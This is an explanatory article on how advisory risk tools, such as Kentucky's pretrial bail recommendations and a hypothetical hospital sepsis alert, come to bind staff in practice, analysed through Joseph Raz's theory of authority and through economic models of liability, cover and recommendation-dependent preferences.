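# Advisory algorithms that become binding in practice inside organizations

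## What advisory algorithms are, and what it means for advice to bind

An advisory algorithm is a formula or computer program that helps someone decide a case. Under the formal rules, that person may reject its output. Courts use these tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, mental health services use them to estimate how likely a patient is to self-harm, and lenders use them to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. In some organizations, staff come to follow the output much as they would an order, even though the rules allow them to reject it. Economists, lawyers and sociologists study how often this happens and why. Whether it is acceptable is a philosophical question, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

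Bail decisions in Kentucky are an example. After an arrest, a pretrial services officer (an employee of the courts) interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking, without the defendant on the line. From June 2011, the officer had to tell the judge the defendant's risk level. If it was low or moderate, the judge also heard a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail, meaning the defendant would not have to post money to leave jail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

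A decision that departs from the recommendation in this way is an override, and it takes very little effort. Albright listened to eight sample calls that were on the agency's website in 2019. In them, officers gave a name, an age, the risk information, the charges and an account of the incident from the police report. The calls were short and judges decided in minutes, but the consequences could last much longer. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man whose bail a Kentucky judge set at $7,500 in 2018, on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

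### Predictions and recommendations

The judge on the telephone hears a risk level and a recommendation. The risk level is a prediction of how likely the defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest before trial. The recommendation is a suggested action, produced by applying a threshold or other rule to that prediction. People tend to call both "the algorithm", which hides the fact that somebody had to choose the rule.

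Kentucky's tool was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, simple enough to score by hand. The state's pretrial agency had derived the points from its own records by regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome. A defendant with a settled address and a job might have another case pending (7 points), a past failure to appear in court (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2), for a total of 13 out of a possible 24. Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, so the officer would report "moderate" and the judge would hear a recommendation to release him without money bail.

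Now suppose that the legislature had attached its recommendation to low-risk defendants only. The man still has 13 points, the officer still reports "moderate", and the judge hears no recommendation at all. The estimate of what he will do is the same in both cases; what has changed is a political decision about how much risk to accept in exchange for fewer people in jail. (Kentucky did in fact move the start of "high" from 13 to 14 points in March 2011, but it changed the points for several answers at the same time, so that episode does not show the effect of the line alone.)

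Albright calls the step from prediction to recommendation a "normative mapping". Predictions rank defendants by risk, but they don't determine what share of defendants a court should hold, so a judge could accept that a defendant's risk was moderate and still require money bail. Kentucky's legislature chose its threshold to shrink the jail population, and judges had been using a different one. According to McKay, about 90 percent of cases in the months just before the law had a low or moderate score, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those.

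Albright describes a range of four ways to combine people and algorithms. In the first, officials decide with no algorithmic information. In the second, they receive only a prediction, as many Kentucky judges did before June 2011. In the third, they receive a prediction and a recommendation, which was Kentucky's arrangement afterwards. In the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome and nobody has discretion. Advisory tools occupy the second and third settings, which get less attention than the extremes, partly because a good deal of research compares those extremes by asking whether an algorithm alone would outperform a human alone. Legal definitions can blur the range further. The definition Albright quotes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, drafted in the US Congress, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making",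 which includes every setting except the first.

### When advice binds

The concern about advisory tools is that an organization can be in the third of these settings on paper and the fourth in practice. This is hard to detect because officials who follow a recommendation may simply agree with it.

Suppose two courts each hear 100 cases in which the tool recommends release without money bail, and each follows the recommendation in 90. The agreement rate, the share of all decisions that match the recommendation, is 90 percent in both. But judges in the lenient court would have released the same 90 people without the tool, while judges in the strict court would have released only 60 of them. The better measure here is the influence rate, which is the share of cases in which officials follow the tool, out of those they would have decided differently on their own. This rate is 0 out of 10 in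 the lenient court and 30 out of 40, or 75 percent, in the strict court, assuming the tool never led a judge to require money bail where they would otherwise have released the person without it. The difference would not show up in records that contain only the recommendation and the final decision.

Advice is binding in practice when people follow it even where they would have judged otherwise, because departing from it is burdensome or risky, or because nobody treats departing as an option. By this definition, advice may not bind even in the strict court. Its judges may have heard "low risk", realized they had been too pessimistic about such defendants, and changed their minds, in which case the prediction served its purpose by persuading them. Kentucky is useful evidence because judges had access to the risk levels before the recommendations were introduced, so Albright could look for an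 effect of the recommendation on its own, and found a large one.

Researchers suspect three reasons why people feel bound by advice they could reject in two words. The first is fear of liability, because a professional who departs from a recommendation expects to answer for it, perhaps in court, if the case ends badly. The second is workload, because a person with minutes for each case has little time to form an independent view that would justify departing from the recommendation. The third is the wish to avoid blame, because someone who followed the recommendation can point to whoever designed it when things go wrong. These reasons overlap. Albright uses "liability" mostly to mean damage to a judge's reputation, which is closer to blame than to lawsuits, and gives the example of New York judges who routinely stated that they released people only because the law forced them to.

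These causes would bind people by making it burdensome or impractical to depart from the tool's advice. Staff may also feel bound because they think the tool has a right to direct them, or that they ought to defer to it. Describing the burdens of departure doesn't adequately explain that sense of obligation.

### Raz's vocabulary of authority

Raz wrote mainly about states and laws, but his terms are easier to understand through a workplace example, such as a parcel driver and a dispatcher at the depot with a live traffic map.

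When the dispatcher radios that there is a long queue on the bridge, she gives the driver a reason to believe it. She is then a theoretical authority, as a doctor is about a diagnosis. When she radios "take the tunnel", and directing routes is her job, she gives the driver a reason to act, which makes her a practical authority. A person can be one without being the other. The traffic reporter on the local station may know just as much about the bridge but has no practical authority over the driver's route.

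Kentucky's risk level is like the news about the queue. The recommendation takes the form of an instruction, but under the rules it is only advice, and much of the difficulty with advisory tools comes from this mixed status.

Suppose next that the drivers generally go where the dispatcher sends them because most of them think she has the right to direct them. She then has de facto authority, which in Raz's sense is effective power over people together with a claim to legitimacy or a belief in it. If the drivers obey only because she can dock their pay, and nobody, including the dispatcher, thinks she has any right to direct them, she has power but no authority of any kind. An algorithm makes no claims on its own behalf, and whether it can have de facto authority is disputed.

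The dispatcher's authority is legitimate only if the drivers actually have reason to treat her instructions as binding, whatever they think. If she reads maps badly, for example, they may lack such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) notes that many theorists outside political philosophy, in a tradition going back to Max Weber, instead call an authority "legitimate" when people generally accept it. In Raz's terms, acceptance makes an authority de facto but does not settle whether it is legitimate.

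The most distinctive part of Raz's account is its explanation of how an instruction binds. Before the dispatcher radioed, the driver was weighing the tunnel's extra length and toll against the fact that the bridge usually clears by nine. If the dispatcher's instruction were just one more consideration, he might weigh it with the others and still choose the bridge. Raz thinks an authoritative directive works differently. It gives the driver a reason to take the tunnel and also a reason not to act on his own considerations for or against doing so. Philosophers call this combination a pre-emptive reason, because the directive replaces the driver's weighing, whereas an ordinary reason would only be added to it. He may still believe the bridge is quicker, but he does not act on that belief.

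The dispatcher's instruction replaces the driver's own views about speed and tolls, but the driver need not ignore the fact that the tunnel is full of smoke. Some philosophers object that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case, and that a driver who checks each time for an exception is back to weighing everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz's main answer is that people should look out for clear exceptions and otherwise follow the rule, which avoids deliberating afresh each time. This complicates the study of overrides, because a judge who occasionally departs from the tool when something is plainly wrong may still be treating it as an authority in every other case.

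Advice could bind a judge in two ways. A judge who would otherwise set bail may follow a recommendation to release because she fears her career will end if she departs from it and the defendant reoffends. She is still weighing the decision, but the personal risk weighs heavily in it. Alternatively, she may treat the recommendation as settling the question and stop weighing it herself. Both decisions look the same in a court's records.

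### The normal justification thesis

Raz's account of authority bears on when the driver would be right to stop weighing. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and answers that authority has to serve the people under it. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's phrase for the function of an authority, which is to mediate "between people and the right reasons that apply to them".

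This leads to Raz's test for authority, the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. It holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second will probably act more in line with the reasons he already has if he treats the first's directives as binding than if he works from those reasons himself. The driver already has reason to deliver the parcels on time and avoid accidents. If he does this better by obeying the dispatcher than by trusting his own sense of the traffic, her instructions bind him. They bind him even on mornings when he would have guessed right, because he cannot tell in advance which mornings those are.

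This kind of authority is therefore piecemeal. The dispatcher may have it over a driver in his first week but not over a colleague who has known the back streets for twenty years, and she may have it about routes but not about how to lift a heavy box. Her instructions should also rest on the reasons the drivers already have, which Raz calls the dependence thesis. She fails this requirement if she sends vans through the tunnel because her brother collects the toll. Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as which road a driver takes on his day off.

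Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* applies this test to decision support in government and treats directives, on Raz's view, as useful heuristics that save people the time and energy of a full deliberation. The test seems to support following a tool that judges better than the officials who use it, but only if following the tool helps them act better on all the reasons that apply to them. A bail judge has more to consider than an accurate forecast. The law requires the lowest bail that will secure the defendant's appearance and public safety. A tool might predict rearrest better than any judge and still base its recommendations on a threshold that jails far more people, or far fewer, than that standard calls for.

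Some philosophers also reject the thesis for human authorities. In an example from Stephen Darwall, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a client would earn more by doing whatever her financial adviser tells her than by choosing investments herself. The thesis seems to give the adviser authority over her, yet it would be odd if he could demand that she comply, or hold her to account when she does not. Raz could reply that the adviser's instructions are conditional (do this if you want to make money) and that she is free not to want it. That reply is harder to use for a judge or a clinician, who is not free to stop caring about public safety or the patient's health. Himma argues that the thesis is false both as a guide for individuals and as a test of a state's legitimacy. Placani (2021) argues that Raz's account requires people to be able to know when an authority meets his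 conditions, and that there are good reasons to doubt they can. Our driver could at least compare arrival times over a few weeks, but a judge never learns whether the defendant she jailed would have come to court.

Advice binds when officials follow it against their own judgment. Whether it binds and whether it should are separate questions that need separate evidence. If it does bind, the evidence also needs to show whether officials follow it because departing from it would have a downside for them or because they have stopped treating the decision as theirs.

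## Whether a tool that claims no authority can have de facto authority

Suppose a hospital installs software to screen patients' records for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. When a patient's estimated risk passes a threshold, the software displays an alert recommending that a nurse draw blood for tests and call a doctor. The hospital states in its manual that nurses may reject these recommendations, but the nurses follow nearly all of them. Whether the software therefore has what Raz calls de facto authority over the nurses depends on exactly how he defines the term.

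### The parts of Raz's definition

Raz defined de facto authority in a 1985 essay, "Authority, Law, and Morality", and in a 1986 book, *The Morality of Freedom*. In the essay, someone has de facto authority if they succeed in imposing their will on many people and either claim to be legitimate or have subjects who believe they are. In the book, Raz gives two features of institutions with de facto authority: "they claim a right to rule" and "they succeed in establishing and maintaining their rule". Viehoff quotes these words in a 2025 draft essay, *Authority and Control*, and finds them too broad.

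Success, the easiest part of de facto authority to observe, means that people mostly do as they are told, so one obedient nurse on a ward of forty isn't enough. A claim to legitimacy is harder to identify, because it takes more than giving instructions or using force. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, quote Raz's phrase for what an authority adds to coercion, "an invocation of the duty to obey". They also recount his example of someone who knocks out people with a dangerous disease and locks them up to protect the public. This may be justified, but it isn't an exercise of authority, because nobody has asked the sick to comply with anything. The remaining part is belief in legitimacy, which doesn't have to be true, so a usurper whom everyone takes for the rightful king still has de facto authority.

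In the essay, either a claim or a belief will do, but the book's two features don't include belief. This difference hardly matters for governments, which routinely claim a right to rule, but it matters a good deal for software, which claims no such right and could qualify as a de facto authority only through what people believe about it.

Neither wording requires that people comply because of the claim or the belief. A junta that claims a right to rule but succeeds only because it has tanks fits the book's wording. Viehoff objects that this fails to distinguish power that depends on people accepting a claim from power that does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition that makes this distinction, in which subjects generally obey a de facto state because many of them, or some important group such as its officials, think it has authority.

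Advisory tools do not seem to claim legitimacy, and Raz thought that every legal authority, even a merely de facto one, necessarily does. *A Pragmatic Reconstruction of Law's Claim to Authority* (Spector 2019) defends his thesis against three criticisms. A court that said its orders were only suggestions would no longer be acting as an authority, and the hospital's managers have said roughly the same about the alerts.

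### The organization as the authority

The claim to authority might come from the people who run the hospital rather than from the software. They can make it through their conduct even if the manual says the alerts are only advisory. Suppose managers set a target of acting on 95 percent of alerts within an hour, publish each ward's score and call in any nurse who lets an alert pass. The nurses would then be under the hospital's authority, and the alert would convey its instructions, as the radio conveyed the dispatcher's.

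Pressure alone doesn't amount to a claim of authority. A manager who tells a nurse to follow the alerts or lose her weekend shifts is making a threat. But if the manager writes that she "failed to comply with the sepsis protocol", that accuses her of breaching a duty, and she has no such duty if the alert is only advice. A reprimand for failing to record a reason holds the nurse responsible for explaining her decision but leaves the decision to her, as Kentucky's rule for judges did on paper. The wording of disciplinary letters is therefore better evidence of what an organization claims than a line in the manual about clinical judgment.

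Managers might reply that they claim only that following alerts is part of the job. Spector discusses a similar criticism of Raz, that legal authorities claim only legal authority, not moral authority. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams contrasts a coworker's request to attend a meeting, which a busy day can outweigh, with a boss's command to attend, which creates an obligation of employment. If the hospital's managers claim only that kind of obligation, it is doubtful that they claim legitimacy in Raz's full sense. But a manager who tells a nurse that she failed her patient is claiming more, that she really ought to have followed the alert's recommendation.

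Like the dispatcher's authority, the hospital's would have limits. An instruction to follow alerts could override the nurse's view that she should finish the medication round first. But she could still reject an alert without defying the hospital if she knew that the patient had refused further treatment.

Attributing the authority to the organization works less well where nurses feel bound even though managers demand and penalize nothing. It is also awkward where the organization's members disagree. If lawyers wrote the manual and ward managers enforce the target, it isn't obvious which group's claim counts as the hospital's. If the directors would be surprised to learn of the reprimands, then arguably they have claimed no authority and the ward managers have claimed their own.

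### Whose view an alert expresses

Even where managers plainly demand compliance, they may not endorse each alert in the way Raz requires. In "Authority, Law, and Morality" he argued that nobody can even claim authority for a directive unless it meets two conditions. It must express, or at least be presented as expressing, someone's view of what its subjects ought to do. Its subjects must also be able to tell what it requires without reconsidering the reasons behind it. An alert easily meets the second condition, because a nurse can understand "draw blood" without working out whether the patient has sepsis.

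The requirement that a flag express someone's view is harder to meet. The software flags the patient in bed 12 because a number it calculated from her pulse, temperature and blood count is above a threshold. The medical director thinks nurses should act on whatever the software flags, but he has never heard of this patient and has no view about her.

Legal philosophers have argued over a case with the same structure. Raz used the requirement that an authoritative directive express someone's view of what ought to be done against Ronald Dworkin, who thought that some legal principles bind people because of their content, not their source. H. L. A. Hart took a milder position, that officials in some legal systems happen to use moral tests to decide what counts as law. In the Leiter Reports blog post *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View*, the legal philosopher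 Brian Leiter describes a challenge from his student Lisa Christensen Gee. She pointed out that when officials apply a moral test because they think they should, the test expresses their own view, so Hart's position seems to meet Raz's requirement. Leiter accepts this for the test itself, but replies that the particular norms that pass it would still bind people without expressing anyone's view of what ought to be done.

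Applied to the hospital, Leiter's reply suggests that the policy of acting on alerts can be authoritative even though a single alert is not. The nurse obeys the policy, and the alert only determines what the policy requires of her this evening, much as a thermometer reading would if she had been told to call a doctor at 39 degrees. In an example from Adams that fits this interpretation, a pedestrian who steps into a crosswalk gives a driver a duty to stop but, unlike a traffic officer, doesn't command him to.

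The comparison with a thermometer is imperfect because a director who chose 39 degrees had a view about feverish patients, while a director who bought a model with hundreds of inputs may have a view only about the model, not about any group of patients. Raz's alternative, that someone presents the directive as expressing a view, is easier to satisfy. If the alert appears under the hospital's name as an instruction from its clinical leadership, the hospital presents it as a judgment, whether or not anyone made one. But the hospital would be making that claim, not the tool.

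A tool that shows only a risk score, with no recommendation, is further from giving a directive. A post on Leiter Reports (2007) describes an idea from the same debate about Raz and Hart, a "partial service" authority that tells people which of their reasons are most relevant and leaves the conclusion to them. A risk score is just information unless a hospital requires nurses to consider sepsis whenever the score is high. The idea would fit a hospital with that requirement, since it would be directing what nurses think about but not what they decide.

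### Whether belief is enough

Suppose that managers set no targets and reprimand nobody, but most nurses follow every alert because they think they have to. This seems to satisfy the definition in Raz's essay, even though nobody has claimed authority. By the Stanford Encyclopedia's standard, it might be enough for an important group, such as the senior nurses who run each shift, to believe this.

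However, the belief has to be in the software's legitimacy, meaning that nurses think they ought to do as it recommends because it recommends it. If they think only that it detects sepsis better than they do, they believe in its accuracy, which makes it at most a theoretical authority for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who described obedience as doing what someone tells you "because he tells you to do it". Adams distinguishes this kind of deference from mere reliance, using the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbors, who may have planned their days around his regular walk. They would have been inconvenienced if he had stayed at home, but he wasn't directing them and didn't know that they depended on him. Nurses who act on alerts because the alerts are usually right are relying on the software in the same way.

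It is also unclear whose authority the nurses would consider legitimate. Weber's test of legitimacy was acceptance, and *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr, 2019) explains that, for Weber, people accept the principles behind a superior's claims to rule. So there must first be a claim. A nurse who thinks she must follow alerts most likely thinks that the hospital requires it. She then believes in the hospital's authority but is mistaken about its instructions. She might conceivably think that the software itself has a right to direct her. People have thought something similar about oracles, but they believed an oracle's words came from a god who had a view about what they should do.

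Under the wording in Raz's essay, a tool that claims no authority can probably still have de facto authority if people believe its authority is legitimate. But when nurses follow an alert, the authority will usually belong to whoever they think is behind it.

### Fear and fatigue

One might say that nurses who comply because they are frightened or tired are not responding to authority. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority* distinguishes commands from coercive orders. To command someone is to communicate an intention to put them under an obligation by that very communication. A robber who demands a wallet wants only the wallet and does not intend to create an obligation. An exhausted nurse who follows the alert because checking the chart would take ten minutes isn't obeying a command either. The alert influences her roughly as the layout of a canteen influences what people eat.

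This seems right about the software but too quick about the hospital, since most authorities back their directives with penalties. According to Star and Delmas, Raz's account implies that governments can generally be legitimate only if they succeed in using force against people who flout some of their directives. *The Nature of Authority* (Himma 2024) makes penalties part of the definition of authority. On this account, an instruction is authoritative only if it comes from a rational, personal being who claims a right to give it under a system that subjects at least acquiesce in. The threat of some detriment must also deter enough disobedience for the system to work. So the nurses' fear would be no evidence against the hospital's authority, and the software could never have authority. More strangely, a hospital that never penalized anyone for ignoring alerts would have issued no authoritative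 instruction about them, even if every nurse felt bound.

People can also treat a rule as authoritative without thinking it legitimate. *A Few Words on Authority* recounts Hart's argument that courts may do this from motives unrelated to the lawmaker's moral legitimacy. Hart called a reason "peremptory" when it cuts off a person's own deliberation. A nurse who cares only about her pension may still treat the protocol as this kind of reason. A tired nurse who has run out of time also stops deliberating, but she doesn't take the alert as a reason to stop.

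Advice can therefore be binding in practice, through fear or lack of time, without anyone having authority.

### Control by say-so

Viehoff's own account makes it easier for a tool to qualify, because his definition doesn't mention a claim to authority. He defines de facto authority as control over what someone does, exercised by say-so, meaning that the person follows a directive because someone takes it to settle what she ought to do. Control through threats, physical force, bribery or persuasion doesn't count. Viehoff names three features of control: the directive represents some action as the thing to do, the person reliably does it even in circumstances where she might have preferred not to, and the directive explains why she is reliable.

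An alert could have all three features. It specifies an action, nurses may perform that action even on days when they would rather not, and the alert may be the reason they do so consistently. Viehoff writes about one person's authority over another, so applying his account to software goes beyond what he argues. But none of the three features involves an intention to bind anyone, whereas Owens and Adams both consider that intention essential to a command. Adams adds that the hearer has to recognize the intention, so a command fails if she thinks it is a joke. A nurse who reads an advisory alert as an order wrongly attributes that intention to it, and on Adams's account there is no command for her to obey.

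Control of this kind comes in degrees. A nurse who follows alerts unless she strongly feels that the patient is well is under weaker control than one who follows them regardless. Control may also be limited in scope, as when a nurse would draw blood because of an alert but wouldn't withhold a drug because of one. An alert can also control a nurse who would have drawn blood anyway, as long as she would have followed it had she disagreed. The influence rate roughly measures this disposition to follow alerts despite disagreeing, although it also includes nurses who came to agree with the alert.

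On Viehoff's account, the person who takes the directive as settling the matter can also be a third party. A nurse may think the alerts are worthless, but if her supervisor takes each one as settling what the nurse ought to do and presses her until she does it, the alerts still have de facto authority over the nurse.

### One alert and four motives

Suppose an alert recommends drawing blood from a patient who looks well to the nurse on duty. She wouldn't have done so on her own judgment, but she follows the recommendation. She may do this because she thinks the alert is accurate, fears discipline, has no time to check, or believes she must. The table gives the result for each motive, assuming that most of her colleagues share it, since Raz's definition concerns power over many people.

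| Her motive | Raz's essay | Viehoff | Himma |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the alert is accurate | No authority, unless managers claim that nurses must comply | No authority, because the alert persuades her | No authority, unless managers claim a right to compliance and penalize refusal |
| She fears discipline | The hospital's authority, if managers claim a duty and don't merely threaten | Authority, if supervisors take the alert as settling what she ought to do; otherwise only power | The hospital's authority, if managers claim a right and staff acquiesce in its rules |
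| She has no time | Influence only, unless managers claim that nurses must comply | Influence only | Influence only, unless managers claim a right to compliance and penalize refusal |
| She believes she must | Authority even without a claim, probably the hospital's | Authority, because she takes the alert as settling the matter | No authority, unless managers really do claim the right and penalize refusal |

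A nurse who follows an alert because she trusts its accuracy is treating it as evidence, but this trust can become deference. Suppose a colleague shows her that the software performs badly on patients recovering from surgery, and this patient is one of them. If she stops following the alert, she was treating it as evidence, but if she follows it anyway because she thinks the decision isn't hers, she has begun to treat it as an authority. Raz's wording implies that if managers claim a right to compliance and get it, the hospital has de facto authority even over nurses who follow alerts only because they find them convincing and never think about obeying anyone. Viehoff's narrower definition avoids this odd result.

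When the nurse acts from fear, whether she is subject to authority depends largely on what the people she fears believe. Her supervisor may sincerely think that an alert settles what a nurse should do, or may instead be worried about an audit, and the auditor about the hospital's insurer. Nobody in this chain may think the alert settles anything, and each person may only be passing on pressure from the next. On Viehoff's account, the nurse would then be subject to considerable power but not to authority.

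Management decisions can also cause a lack of time. If managers cut the number of nurses on a shift until nobody has time to check an alert against the patient's chart, they get the nurses to follow the software's recommendations without claiming that the nurses have a duty to do so. The managers are exercising power over the nurses, but not authority with respect to the alerts.

The nurse who believes she must comply is the clearest case of de facto authority for Raz and Viehoff, but that authority can end easily. If her belief comes from a misunderstanding during training, a manager could correct it by reading the manual to the staff. For Himma, the alert never had authority over her, and the hospital would not have had it either if managers had not claimed it.

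### What an observer would need to know

To classify a real ward, an observer would need to know what managers do when a nurse rejects an alert, and whether they say she broke a rule, made a poor judgment or left a form incomplete. The observer would also need to know why nurses follow alerts, which a record of their actions doesn't show. The most useful facts are what nurses would do if one thing changed. If they learned that the software had become less accurate while the policy stayed the same, those who had treated alerts as evidence would reject more of them. Nurses who had feared discipline would act differently if credibly promised none, those who had been rushed if given more staff, and those who had thought alerts compulsory if clearly reminded that they are optional.

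These tests are harder to interpret when motives overlap. A nurse who is both afraid and short of time might keep complying when only one pressure is lifted, so an observer who removed the pressures one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Interviewing nurses wouldn't be enough either. On Viehoff's account, whether a frightened nurse is under authority or merely under threat depends on whether her supervisors think the alert settles what she ought to do, so the observer would have to interview the supervisors too.

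## Theories of why staff follow advice they are free to reject

An official may follow advice because rejecting it could have bad consequences for her, or because she knows too little about the case to do anything else. Economists have modeled both possibilities. None of the models requires officials to believe that a tool has a right to direct them, but their predictions differ about when officials will comply and which mistakes they will let through.

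### Cover for a release that goes wrong

The judge in Albright's model cares only about damage to her reputation. If she sets money bail and the defendant can't pay, he stays in jail, and her reputation suffers some damage because nobody can confirm that he would have caused trouble. If he pays, leaves jail and then commits misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest), her reputation suffers no damage, because her caution looks justified. The expected damage from setting money bail is therefore the chance that it leads to detention, multiplied by the damage a detention does to her reputation.

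If a judge releases a defendant without money bail, she bears a loss only if he commits misconduct. Her expected loss from release is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame she would get for it. She chooses whichever option has the lower expected loss.

Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to a detention and 10 to misconduct after release, and money bail leads to detention half the time. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5 for every defendant. Release has a lower expected loss only if the risk of misconduct is below 5 percent, since 5 percent of 10 is 0.5. For a defendant with a 7 percent risk, release has an expected loss of 0.7, so she sets money bail.

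Now suppose the legislature recommends release for defendants like him. If he commits misconduct, the judge can say she followed the legislature's advice, which reduces the cost to her from 10 to 6. The expected cost of releasing him falls to 0.42, which is less than 0.5, so she releases him. Her threshold has risen from 5 percent to about 8.3 percent, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. The recommendation makes no difference to a defendant at 3 percent, whom she would have released anyway, or to one at 12 percent, for whom she still sets money bail. Its overall effect depends on how many defendants fall between the two thresholds.

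The same reasoning works in reverse. If the tool recommends money bail and the judge releases the defendant anyway, her penalty for the defendant's misconduct might be 15 instead of 10, and her threshold would fall to about 3.3 percent. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. It is hard to know how much this added to the anger, since a killing by someone out on low bail would have caused an outcry anyway.

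In this model, a judge who rejects a recommendation to release a defendant faces no penalty. She only gives up the protection that following it would have given her. This pressure is weaker than a threat, but it can change just as many decisions.

Albright compares this account with a simpler one, in which recommendations affect judges only by informing them. Kentucky's judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so if the simpler account were right, the new recommendation should have changed nothing. If the recommendation gave judges cover, they should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before. The data fit the second prediction. This is evidence against the simpler account, but it doesn't show that judges were protecting their reputations. A judge who thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy would also have released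 more of these defendants, without thinking about her career.

### The recommendation as a costly default

In the model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), a decision-maker suffers an extra loss if she rejects a tool's recommendation and turns out to be wrong. She and the tool's designer otherwise agree about how bad each kind of mistake is, and each has information the other lacks. The extra loss gives her a reason to treat the recommendation as a default, even if she interprets it perfectly.

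Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a test. An unnecessary test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed disease as a loss of 9, so testing is worthwhile if the risk of disease is above 10 percent. A tool recommends the test, but after also considering what the patient has told her, the doctor puts the risk at 7 percent. The expected loss is 0.63 if she skips the test and 0.93 if she orders it, so she should skip it. But if missing a disease after rejecting the recommendation would mean an extra loss of 9 for her, her expected loss from skipping the test rises to 1.26, and she orders it, just as she would have without the information from the patient.

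The extra loss might come from audits or lawsuits. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, and that a hiring manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the algorithm had also recommended the candidate. The extra loss might also be psychological. In prospect theory, an influential account of how people make risky choices, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the recommendation sets the doctor's reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, the extra loss from a missed disease is exactly 9.

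Loss aversion makes people reluctant to reject risky advice as well as cautious advice, so a recommendation not to test would make the doctor hold off until the risk reached about 18 percent. Audits and lawsuits, however, mostly punish people who took a risk against cautious advice. An insurer may complain about an unnecessary test, but the patient is unlikely to sue, and nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Fear of audits and lawsuits should therefore make "test" and "detain" hard to reject but leave "release" fairly easy to reject. Kentucky's recommendation was to release, so Albright's idea of cover is a better explanation there than a penalty for departing.

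The penalty for rejecting a recommendation and being wrong matters most in uncertain cases. A doctor who is sure that the patient is healthy can ignore the penalty because she expects to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess expect people with less experience, or less information about the case, to follow recommendations more. If the penalty is heavy and the tool has much less information than its user, people can make better decisions without a recommendation.

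This changes if rejecting the recommendation burdens the doctor whether or not her decision turns out well. Suppose she has to fill in a form and call a supervisor, which she counts as a loss of 1.5. An unnecessary test is a loss of only 1, so she will order the test even when she is certain that the patient doesn't need it.

McLaughlin and Spiess count all this extra compliance as a loss, but only because they assume that the decision-maker and the designer agree about how serious different mistakes are. They acknowledge that where the two disagree, pressure to comply may improve decisions from the designer's point of view. Kentucky's legislature could have welcomed such pressure, since it wanted fewer people in jail than the state's judges did.

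### Withholding some recommendations

One remedy McLaughlin and Spiess propose is to recommend less often whichever option people are too afraid to reject. Another is for the tool to return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. If nobody can get into trouble for departing from "don't know", people are free to use their own information in those cases. They show that with "don't know" as a third option, a designer can always find a rule that leads to decisions at least as good on average as those of the person alone or the algorithm alone.

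Withholding information can help even when a tool displays only a risk score, since a doctor may read a high score as advice to test. Hiding middling scores would hurt a doctor who feared no penalty, but one who does fear a penalty can gain more from the freedom to use her own judgment than she loses in information.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested how people respond to different recommendations in a simulated hiring experiment with 1,083 people recruited online. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. They knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, as were 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Anyone who made the best use of either piece of information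 alone would have been right 76 percent of the time. Participants could earn a $2 bonus if one of their decisions, chosen at random, was correct.

Some participants had no algorithm. Others had either a "predictive" algorithm, which made the recommendations that would be right most often if the algorithm decided alone, or a "complementary" one, which ignored engineers on the assumption that people would hire them without help. Each algorithm also had a version that withheld its recommendation for two of the five personality types.

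| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Departures from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | n/a |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, some withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, some withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Withholding some recommendations improved decisions with the predictive algorithm. With the complementary algorithm, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Designing the recommendations around what people didn't already know helped more than withholding some of them. Participants often, but not consistently, rejected bad advice about engineers, and 376 of the 961 who received recommendations misunderstood something about their algorithm.

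The experiment doesn't test the idea that staff follow advice because rejecting it carries a penalty. Participants who were wrong lost the same chance of a bonus whether they had followed the advice or rejected it. The experiment shows that people can override advice fairly sensibly when they have nothing to fear from doing so, but a nurse or a judge may have something to fear.

Withholding recommendations could also backfire if people follow them for the protection they offer. Without the recommendation, Albright's judge would again face a penalty of 10 if the defendant with a 7 percent risk of misconduct committed it, and she would go back to setting money bail.

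### Approving what one has not examined

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can reverse anything her subordinate proposes. But if she knows nothing about the options, choosing one herself could be disastrous, whereas the subordinate's proposal probably suits her reasonably well as long as their interests overlap. So she approves it, and the subordinate has real authority. Approving is the best she can do with what she knows, so laziness and fear of blame aren't needed to explain her choice.

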